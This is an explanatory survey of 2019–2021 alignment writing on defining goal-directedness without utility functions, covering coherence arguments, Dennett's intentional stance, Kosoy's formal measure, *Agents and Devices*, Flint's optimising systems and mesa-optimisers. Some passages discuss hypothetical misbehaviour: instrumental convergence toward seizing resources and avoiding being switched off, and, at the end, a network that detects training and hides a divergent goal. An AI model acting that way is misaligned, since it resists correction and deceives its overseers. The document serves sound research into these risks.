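# Defining goal-directedness without utility functions: the criteria proposed in AI alignment writing, 2019–2021

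## Why utility functions could not say what a goal-directed system is

A system is goal-directed to the degree that it acts to bring about some goal. A person training for a marathon is highly goal-directed and a falling rock is not at all, while people disagree about thermostats, chess programs and language models. Goal-directedness matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because the best-known arguments for catastrophic risk from AI concern systems that pursue goals. A system that is very good at pursuing a goal its makers did not want is a threat in a way that a very good calculator is not. To apply such an argument to a particular system, one has to know whether it has goals in the relevant sense.

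Alignment writers long took their definition of goal-directedness from economics and decision theory, where having goals means maximising a utility function. Between late 2018 and 2021, several of them came to think that this definition fails because anything, even a rock, can be described as maximising a utility function. They then proposed other definitions to try to avoid this problem.

### Utility functions and coherence arguments

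A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent, or whatever is choosing, prefers. An agent maximises expected utility by picking the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If an apple is worth 10 to an agent, a pear 4 and nothing 0, then a coin flip between an apple and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is more than the 4 for a guaranteed pear, so the agent will take the coin flip.

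In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem, usually shortened to VNM, about preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of mutually exclusive outcomes. An agent's preferences between lotteries match the maximisation of some expected utility exactly when they obey four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that some mix of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same amount of a third lottery into both A and B does not change the preference between them.

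The usual argument for obeying these axioms is that an agent that violates them loses something it wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the stock example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. It will pay a tiny sum to swap its apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and another to swap the pear for an apple. It ends up with the apple it started with and less money, which it could have used to buy fruit.

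A coherence argument generalises this to the claim that, if an agent's preferences do not fit expected utility maximisation, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Whether any theorem proves a claim this strong is disputed. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies it, and one commenter replied that the denial needs a stronger case against completeness. The objection that changed the discussion of goal-directedness grants the general claim but disputes the conclusions people had drawn from it.

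### From "superintelligent" to "dangerous"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, predicted from these arguments that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. He reasoned that losing things for nothing is a defect, and that if a human can spot it in advance, a strong enough optimisation process should find and remove it too. He concluded that humans should not expect to catch a superintelligent system in an incoherent choice, and should model it as an expected utility maximiser.

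The next step was instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve a wide range of final goals and so are likely to be pursued. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, and neither could continue its work if it were switched off. Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The full argument was that a superintelligent system would be coherent, and that a coherent system would pursue goals dangerously. If this held, one could infer that a system was dangerous from its intelligence alone, without knowing what it was built to do.

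People disagree about whether Yudkowsky ever meant the whole chain. On a more modest reading, he claimed only that expected utility is the right mathematics for agents that already have goals. But readers took away the stronger version, which is the one Shah argued against.

### Shah's construction

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, offered a recipe for turning any behaviour at all into the maximisation of a utility function. Picture a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, with a long table of random numbers fixing each twitch. Let h be the history so far, everything the robot has observed and done, and let a be an action it could take next. The robot's policy is the rule that leads from each history to an action. Now define:

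U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a given history h, and 0 otherwise.

If the next entry in the table corresponds to a jerk of the left arm, U assigns 1 to jerking the left arm and 0 to every other action. After a thousand steps the robot has scored 1,000, the highest possible score, so it is a perfect maximiser of U. A robot that departed from the table even once would score at most 999. The same construction works for every other policy, because it doesn't depend on the robot twitching. A shorter variant assigns utility 1 to the complete history of the universe that actually occurs and 0 to every other history.

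Leike, Krueger and colleagues had used a version of this trick shortly before, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for the hopeful purpose of showing that a reward function that produces good behaviour exists. They let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends, and imagined rewarding the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. Any policy that is optimal for this reward stays inside H with probability 1. They acknowledged that this leaves practical questions open, such as whether a system could learn the function from a reasonable amount of data.

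One of that paper's authors later pointed out a gap in Shah's formula. Suppose the robot's battery will die at step 1,000 unless the robot stops twitching once to plug itself in. Stopping loses 1 unit of utility but allows thousands of further steps worth 1 each, so twitching until the battery dies is no longer the best policy under U. Setting utility to 0 permanently after the first departure from twitching fixes the problem. Assuming that the run never ends, as Shah said he had been doing, also fixes it, and his conclusion holds either way.

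The construction proves that every behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function if whole histories count as the outcomes. Besides the robot, Shah described an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and another that follows a randomly generated policy. Neither seems to have goals, but both maximise some utility function, and nobody can run a money pump on either of them. So the fact that a system fits expected utility maximisation does not imply that it has goals.

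This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms mostly concern probabilities. When each choice leads to one known history, only transitivity still applies, and ranking the chosen history above the others satisfies it automatically. In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way of compressing a description. There are infinitely many lotteries over N outcomes, but if an agent obeys the axioms, N numbers are enough to recover all its choices. The axioms don't restrict what those numbers are, and the risk depends on them.

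To the objection that the twitching robot is stupid and the worry is about intelligent systems, Shah replied that an agent could contain an excellent predictive model of the world that has no influence on what it does. He agreed that no one would build such an agent, but that is a fact about what people choose to build. His point does not affect the separate argument that people will build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful. He also expected systems with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone has managed to write down must be fairly simple.

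A robot whose motors are driven by random numbers fits a utility function, even though it doesn't want to twitch. A superintelligent system trying to maximise its lifetime total of twitches also fits one, but it might well seize resources to protect its motors, which the random robot won't do. Describing both systems by utility functions misses this dangerous difference between them.

Yudkowsky later objected, in a comment on the post, that this misses the real argument. He argued that training that grades a system on later outcomes penalises going in circles, so it would remove any unusual preference for histories that contain circular trades. Another commenter replied that the objection adds a missing premise, that developers train systems to care about outcomes. This premise is plausible, but it is a claim about training and doesn't follow from coherence alone.

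### Ngo on states and trajectories

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, found that the argument still fails if the utility function ranges over something more sensible than the whole histories Shah used. The VNM axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's prediction is about behaviour observed over time. The preferences are also hypothetical, since nobody can watch an agent choose among mutually exclusive outcomes more than once. To connect the axioms to the prediction, one has to decide whether an outcome is a state (the world at one instant) or a trajectory (the whole course of the world from beginning to end).

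A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, the traveller has paid $150 to end up in the same place, much like the agent with the fruit. But if outcomes are trajectories, these choices can be coherent, because the traveller may like round trips. Any series of choices can be defended this way, since some utility function ranks the trajectory containing exactly those choices highest. Coherence is therefore trivial when outcomes are trajectories, and Shah's result applies again.

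The state reading looks more promising. It resembles standard reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward and defines the value of a state as a fixed amount for being there plus the expected value of acting in the best way afterwards. An agent would count as coherent if a single assignment of these fixed amounts to states explained all its choices. One difficulty is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though Ngo granted that very capable systems would mostly preserve theirs.

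A more serious problem, he thought, was that states leave out some goals people really have. An author might want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any one moment can't settle whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly are in a similar position. Such agents can break the rules for states without making any mistake by their own standards, so a coherence argument framed in terms of states does not apply to them.

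Even an agent that cares only about states would never be shown to be incoherent by its behaviour. The traveller comes home sunburnt, slightly older and with memories of the trip, which is strictly speaking a different state from the one at the start, and no axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about the difference. Ngo later added that an agent that is indifferent between all states is coherent whatever it does, and that where an agent acts on uncertain beliefs, any finite run of behaviour can be justified by some sufficiently odd set of starting beliefs.

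In ordinary life, people ignore some differences between outcomes without noticing. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second ice cream comes with a memory of having refused the first. But this relies on human judgement about which differences matter, and the coherence theorems don't include that judgement. One commenter proposed treating two trajectories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world would favour one over the other. No such process favours a particular order of a robot's twitches, so the twitching robot would no longer count as maximising a utility function. Ngo answered that an argument of this kind depends on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence then adds little to it.

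Ngo recommended that people stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and speak instead of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He has since added a note that he is no longer confident the two definitions are useful, though he stands by the general argument. This weakens the post's formal analysis more than its objection, because anyone who wants to predict behaviour from coherence would still have to say what the outcomes are.

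### The exchange of 2021

Katja Grace, the researcher behind the AI Impacts page on coherence, accepted Shah's construction but denied that it settled much. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) observed that Shah reasoned about logical implication, while forecasts about AI are a matter of probability. If every behaviour is consistent with expected utility maximisation, coherence never reduces the probability of any behaviour to zero, but it may still shift the probabilities a great deal.

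Grace also argues that an observer can always invent a utility function that makes a system's behaviour rational, but the system may not have that utility function. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week to get morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 a week for a package that includes morning classes they can't attend. The program may just value agreeing to things. But if it actually contains a preference for its user having money, and has weighed that preference differently in each comparison, then it is losing something it values and has a reason to change.

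To show that inner conflict can be real while behaviour stays the same, she describes two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy sitting there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea. We expect the two cars to behave differently later.

Grace therefore argued from a force that pushes systems toward coherence, instead of from the theorem. Systems may notice their own inconsistencies and reform themselves, designers may reform them, and competition may favour the consistent ones. According to AI Impacts, a system will reform itself only if it detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for fixing it to be worthwhile, and can change its own preferences. It also has to respond by becoming more coherent, when it could instead conclude that losing money is fine.

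Grace guessed that such a process ends near where it began. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push harder in a consistent direction, which looks more goal-directed. Grace presented these as plausible hypotheses and left open how strong the force is. Humans are a reason for caution, since after hundreds of thousands of years they still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries.

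Shah replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Grace's post (2021). He said that Grace's argument works if one starts with an agent that cares about reasonably simple things, but that this already assumes goal-directedness. He had been disputing the claim that a superintelligent system must care about something at all. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems that "caring" would describe poorly, and he thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

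Grace suggested separating "weakly has goals" from "strongly has goals", and with that distinction she and Shah largely agreed. Coherence may move a system from weak goals to strong ones, though how forcefully is unknown. It does not support the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals", and Grace thought the force probably vanishes where a system has no goals at all. Another commenter proposed changing "imply" in Shah's title to "entail", because in everyday English "imply" suggests only that something is likely, and the post now uses "entail".

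In the same thread, Ngo made the more basic objection that Grace's reply depends on preferences that exist inside a system, separately from its behaviour, without saying what those preferences are. A footnote in her post describes them only as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to health points, the number that measures how close a video game character is to dying. One could prove theorems about health points within a class of games, for instance that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, or that anyone knows what the theorem would mean for them.

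Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, replied that if coherence arguments showed that doctors doing triage should reason as though patients had health points, that would be a real advance in medicine. Ngo agreed about triage, but said the trouble would start when somebody tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. A liver designer needs to know about cells and metabolic pathways, and someone trying to understand an AI system's goals needs to know about its concepts and desires and how they affect its thinking. The analogy allows that utility functions can be useful, as health points might be in triage. But the theorems apply only after someone has identified a system's preferences, and the original question was how to identify them.

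Adam Shimi, who co-wrote the 2021 literature review on goal-directedness, was more hopeful about keeping utility functions. He expected that the right restrictions on which ones count would capture most of what matters. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, had already tried to distinguish systems that can merely be modelled as maximisers from those that it is a good idea to model that way.

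The replacement criteria fall into three kinds, based on the evidence needed to tell whether a system meets them. Behavioural criteria depend only on what a system does, or would do, in various situations, and some versions keep the utility function but require it to be simple. Mechanistic criteria depend on the computation inside the system, such as whether it contains a search process or a stored representation of an objective. Planning-based criteria, such as the six abilities that Ngo listed in 2020, depend on whether the system chooses among possible courses of action by their predicted outcomes.

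## Criteria based on behaviour: prediction, simplicity and adaptation

Behavioural criteria in alignment writing often start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work on what it takes for something to have beliefs and desires. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works out how its parts are arranged and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it works as its designer intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one asks what the system believes and wants, and assumes it will act rationally on both.

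There are three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An engineer could in principle follow the voltages through its circuits, and a programmer could step through its code by hand. Anyone else does better by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are. They can then predict in a second, and usually correctly, that it won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it.

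Dennett recognised that the intentional stance can be applied to anything. One can describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but this predicts only that the lectern will not move, which we could predict without ascribing beliefs or desires to it. For Dennett, something really has beliefs and desires only if ascribing them gives us predictions that we could not get as easily in another way. Alignment writers drew on this to propose that a system is goal-directed if ascribing goals to it predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heat" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same things.

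Ngo objected in 2020 that the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows roughly which goals to expect. We can predict chess computers because we know what people build them for, and other people because we are people ourselves. Neither kind of knowledge helps us much with a neural network with a trillion parameters. If such a network gives helpful answers, it might want to help, want high ratings, or want nothing, and all three guesses may predict the same next answer. Ngo thought that a theory of agency should explain how far our intuitions about human goals extend to artificial systems, whereas Dennett's approach takes those intuitions for granted.

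### Fernandez on the shortest explanation

Dennett also left open what makes one explanation better than another. Fernandez suggested two measures in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. The first is how much effort a prediction takes. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but asking what one would do in its place to win usually makes more sense, even if the answer is less accurate. The second is the length of a computer program that predicts the system's behaviour. The system is goal-directed if the shortest such program models it as an expected utility maximiser.

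By the second measure, Shah's twitching robot is not goal-directed, even though Shah proved that it maximises a utility function. One program that predicts the robot contains its table of random numbers and reads out the next entry. Another contains a model of the world, a procedure for choosing the best action, and the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot actually does. The second program can't evaluate that utility function without knowing what the robot actually does, so it needs the table as well. This makes it much more complex than the first program, but its predictions are no better. Fernandez compared the utility function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and did it, which fits any event after it has happened.

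The length of a program depends on the programming language. But a program in one language will run in another if one adds a fixed-length interpreter, so two people who use different languages will disagree about a system by at most a constant number of bits. This constant matters less for complicated systems than for a thermostat, where it may be larger than the difference one is trying to measure.

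Shah replied that the criterion is too broad to support arguments about AI risk. For many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the measure of effort, which depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker against the measure of length, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop probably doesn't represent it as having desires.

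Another commenter raised a problem with both measures. To find out whether a proposed AI design is best modelled as a maximiser, one has to predict how it would behave and compare this with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can predict its behaviour can check directly whether it would deceive people, without first asking whether it is goal-directed.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

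Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, proposed a formal definition of goal-directedness based on simplicity. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Let π be the policy to be judged, U a utility function, and ζ a prior, meaning here a set of assumptions about how the environment responds to actions. Let ζ₀ be a default prior that gives some probability to every computable environment and more to the simpler ones. D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures, in bits, how far ζ departs from ζ₀.

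The policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies:

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Given a goal U and assumptions ζ about the world, π scores at least g if every policy that serves the goal at least as well as π takes at least g bits more to write down than the goal and assumptions together. The final score uses the goal and assumptions that make it highest. Since π is itself one of these policies, its score can never exceed K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ). A high score therefore requires behaviour that is much more complicated than the goal behind it.

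Suppose the twitching robot's table has 1,000 random entries, each "left" or "right". The policy takes about 1,000 bits to write down, because random entries can't be compressed. Shah's utility function contains the same table, so it also takes about 1,000 bits. With the default assumptions, D is 0, and the robot's score for this goal is about 1,000 − 1,000 − 0 = 0.

Attributing other goals to the robot doesn't raise its score. A utility function that gives every history the same value might take 10 bits, but never moving would satisfy it just as well, and that policy also takes about 10 bits. Encoding the table in the prior, by assuming that any departure from the table leads to disaster, would raise D by about 1,000 bits. Shah's agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A also scores about zero, because its policy is very short.

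Suppose a system plays a game well. The rules take 300 bits to describe and the goal of winning takes 50, while every policy that wins as often takes at least 900. The score is then at least 900 − 350 = 550. But Kosoy noticed that a program containing the rules, the goal and an instruction to search through every possible game would play perfectly and take only a little more than 350 bits. If only length counts, this program reduces the score to nearly zero.

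Kosoy's first solution was to replace K with a measure that combines a program's length, its memory use and the logarithm of its running time. Searching through 2ⁿ possibilities then adds about as much to the measure as storing n bits. The program that searches every game is short, but its long running time now counts against it, so the good player can keep its 550.

Kosoy later realised that the version based on length alone also works, but for a different kind of case. An agent that starts from the default prior has to cope with every computable environment, which no program can do perfectly, however long it runs. No computer could carry out a policy with an infinite score, which Kosoy calls perfectly goal-directed. For a fixed goal and prior, a higher score also means more expected utility, because the shortest policy that can match π only gets longer as π improves.

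Fernandez and Kosoy both still define a goal as a utility function, but they penalise complicated ones. Kosoy's utility functions still range over whole histories, so they can represent the musician who wants to play an entire song, which was a problem for utility functions over states. But nobody can yet use Kosoy's definition to test a real system. No program can compute K in general, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of evaluating g for a given policy as an open problem.

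### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned Dennett's idea into something that can be calculated, at least for a toy world. They compared two hypotheses about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. If it is a device, a rule leads directly from its inputs and earlier outputs to its next output. If it is an agent, it has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with some probability ε of doing something else. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many possible devices or many possible agents, and each starts with a probability of 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives:

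P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The toy world was a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which the experimenters moved a yellow triangle up, down, left or right. A device could react only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

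The table shows how badly each hypothesis fitted six paths. Misfit is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under the hypothesis, so lower is better. A difference of 7 means the moves were about a thousand times more likely under the hypothesis with the lower misfit.

| Path of the triangle | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
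| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Most of these results agree with intuition. A rule for turning at walls explains the wall-follower's path more simply than a desire to avoid them. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took a roundabout route of 66 steps instead of 36, because a system that reacts only to the square in front of it would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all. This partly answers another of Ngo's complaints about the intentional stance, that it doesn't allow for systems that try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions. However, the allowance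 for mistakes is crude, because it treats them as random slips, while people often repeat the same mistake.

The random path is the part of the experiment closest to Shah's robot. The method gives it a 0.92 probability of being a device, although both hypotheses fit it very badly. Because the method compares only these two hypotheses, the probability shows only which one fits less badly.

For the path with a change of target, Orseau and colleagues got the result in the table by assuming that agents can occasionally switch goals. When they required an agent to keep one goal throughout, its misfit rose from 30.3 to 92.1, well above the device's 64.5, so the same moves looked like those of a device. The choice of goals also matters. A triangle whose goal was to visit every corner of the grid would have matched none of the hypotheses. Ngo's objection applies here almost unchanged, because the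 experimenters had to supply the list of likely goals.

Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar point about the formal models that behavioural measures assume. A relative measure can still be useful as long as people agree on the frame. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), on the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal, cites *Agents and Devices* as its closest predecessor.

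For systems outside the toy world, Orseau and colleagues suggested weighting every computable device by the length of its program. They met the same difficulty as Kosoy, because one possible device is a program that works out what an agent with a certain goal would do and does it. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. They too proposed penalising computing time.

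### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by how a closed physical system moves through its configuration space, the set of all possible arrangements of its parts. An optimising system tends to move toward a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and must keep moving toward the same target set when something perturbs it along the way. The definition doesn't use a utility function or divide the world into an agent and an environment.

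Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the current guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

A team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint fits both the definition and our intuitions about goals. The configuration space contains every arrangement of the people and materials, and the target set contains the arrangements in which the house matches the blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls on a table don't fit the definition, because if someone moves one while they are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement. Shah's robot doesn't fit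 it either, because if someone pushes it across the floor, it keeps twitching wherever it ends up.

A bottle cap fails too, because the basin is no larger than the target set. The cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which is a small set of places compared with everywhere they could be, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

A growing tree meets Flint's criterion, which is harder to reconcile with our intuitions. Its target set contains the configurations in which it is fully grown. It will keep growing toward that set if someone moves the soil or cuts off a branch, and it can sprout again even after being felled at the base. Flint pointed out that no machine recovers so well from such damage. But few people would say that a tree has goals in the way builders do, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets the criterion. Flint accepted both as optimising systems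 and described goal-directed agents as a subset of such systems, but gave no rule for identifying them.

Two of Flint's measurements come close to such a rule. One is robustness, the number and size of the perturbations that a system can withstand. A barrier across the valley stops a rolling ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The other is retargetability, whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball somewhere else, but no tiny change to the valley would redirect a rolling ball. A tree is in between, because retargeting it would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

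One reviewer argued that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different environments toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, a pandemic and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems, though they call for very different precautions from AI. Another commenter found the definition too narrow. A program can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation, without moving gradually toward the answer, so there is no path to perturb.

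### Flexibility in rats and machines

Flint perturbs a system's surroundings and checks whether the system still reaches the same outcome. Shah had proposed a different kind of test in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, written just before his post on coherence, which changes something that matters to the supposed goal and checks whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose one program plays noughts and crosses by working out the consequences of each move, and another looks up its moves in a huge table. They play identically under the usual rules, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program adapts while the second plays as before and loses. Shah suggested that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal.

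Psychologists have used a test of this kind on animals for decades. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made the pellets repulsive to some of the rats by letting them eat pellets away from the lever and injecting these rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When they gave the rats the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, so the rats couldn't discover during the test that it now led to something nasty. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had separately learned about the pellets.

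Adams found that the result depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed much less after the pellets had lost their appeal. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked them. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second habitual. During training, both kinds of rats press the lever and eat the pellets, so watching them then would not reveal which is which.

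People still disagree about what such behaviour implies. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, describes a debate among researchers of animal minds over whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. But outcome devaluation, as psychologists call the method, does distinguish two things that "pressing a lever for food" can mean. It also doesn't require a complete list of possible goals, because the experimenter tests one candidate at a time. The experimenter still has to think of the right candidate and find a way to make it worthless to the animal. It isn't obvious how to do this with an AI system whose goals nobody chose.

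A related criterion varies the effects of a system's actions rather than the value of the outcome. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. *Discovering Agents*, a post about the same work, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

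In *Discovering Agents*, whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether its history is treated as part of it and on how much time it has to adapt. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, while the finished policy keeps doing what it learned.

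### Shimi's case for behaviour

All these tests draw on what a system does or would do, and Adam Shimi argued that a definition should draw on nothing else. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), Shimi described goal-directedness as, to a first approximation, trying to accomplish a goal, and wanted to make the concept clear enough for people to check for it while they train AI systems. In a separate post that year, Shimi claimed that two systems that would behave the same way in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a giant lookup table and the other a little person making decisions. Shimi's reason was that people want the concept in order to predict whether a system will be safe and useful, and that both depend only on behaviour.

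One commenter replied that this gets the causes in the wrong order. Even if safety depends only on behaviour, something inside the system produces that behaviour, and "goal-directedness" might be a good name for it. Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will punch us, but anger is an internal state. Defining it in terms of punching would leave out angry people who only fantasise about punching and include people who are pretending to be angry.

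Shimi conceded that the original argument probably fails, but still held that identical behaviour should mean identical goal-directedness. Ngo doubted that two systems could ever behave identically while thinking differently, because no finite lookup table covers every situation, and two generally intelligent systems that behaved alike everywhere would almost certainly be thinking in much the same way.

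The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Shimi never suggested that one could measure goal-directedness by watching a system. Nobody can observe a system in every possible environment, so in practice one has to look inside it to work out what it would do. Shimi repeated in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* that the aim was to understand which range of behaviours we are worried about, and that checking for them would probably require knowledge of the system's structure.

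In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Shah raised a more serious worry about definitions based on prediction. According to the argument for AI risk, a system will do something new and catastrophic once deployed because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" only means that the system's behaviour is predictable from the intentional stance, the definition restates what the argument was supposed to explain, and one still has to ask why the behaviour should be predictable in that way.

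Orseau and colleagues used the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as an example of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. The network plays well without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description. Ngo used another of AlphaGo's networks to argue for examining how a system works internally. The full program searches through many possible continuations of the game, and the network alone does not. This difference would be hard to detect from their moves, but someone who knows about it can better predict how each will play in a position that is new to both.

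## Criteria based on internal structure: search and represented objectives

Testing for search is one way to distinguish AlphaGo's full program from its networks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities for those that score highly on an objective function, and that represents this function explicitly.

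The definition has four parts, which are easy to see in a program that finds the shortest route through a maze. The search space is the set of possible routes. The program searches by generating routes and comparing them. The objective is that shorter routes are better. The program represents this objective explicitly, in a line of code that takes a route and returns its length. If a programmer changed that line to count left turns, the program would look for routes with few left turns. A program that had memorised the turns for this one maze would give the same answer without searching.

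A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by considering various things that might keep water in a bottle. Most networks that classify images aren't optimisers either. The training process searches for settings that produce few errors, and the finished network just applies them.

However, training might produce a network that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and call the process that trained it the base optimiser. The base objective is what training rewards, the mesa-objective is what the network's own search aims at, and the behavioural objective is whatever the system appears to be optimising. Only a mesa-optimiser has a mesa-objective, but even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though it may be no more informative than Shah's function that gives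 1 to whatever the system does.

### Why they looked inside

Suppose a system learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. A reward for reaching red things would have given it the same scores. In a new maze, the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The system may go to the doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects. Training selected it for reaching doors either way, but if it goes to the red objects, its own goal seems to be something else.

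In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger used a similar maze, with a green arrow at the exit, to explain why the definition is internal. The host, Daniel Filan, had objected that training selects mainly for behaviour, and that people know very little about what happens inside networks, so behaviour ought to be easier to predict. Hubinger replied that a network heading for the arrow, a network heading for the exit and a network with no goal at all could behave identically in training. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If training prefers simple networks, for example, we need to know how simple an optimiser's internal structure is to judge whether training is likely to produce an optimiser.

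This example shows that behaviour during training is not enough to identify a system's goal. Behaviour in other tests may still be enough, since anyone who thinks of moving the arrow can see what the network does. But Hubinger also worried about a network that detects it is in training and heads for the exit so that training won't remove its preference for arrows. Moving the arrow would not expose that network if it detected the test.

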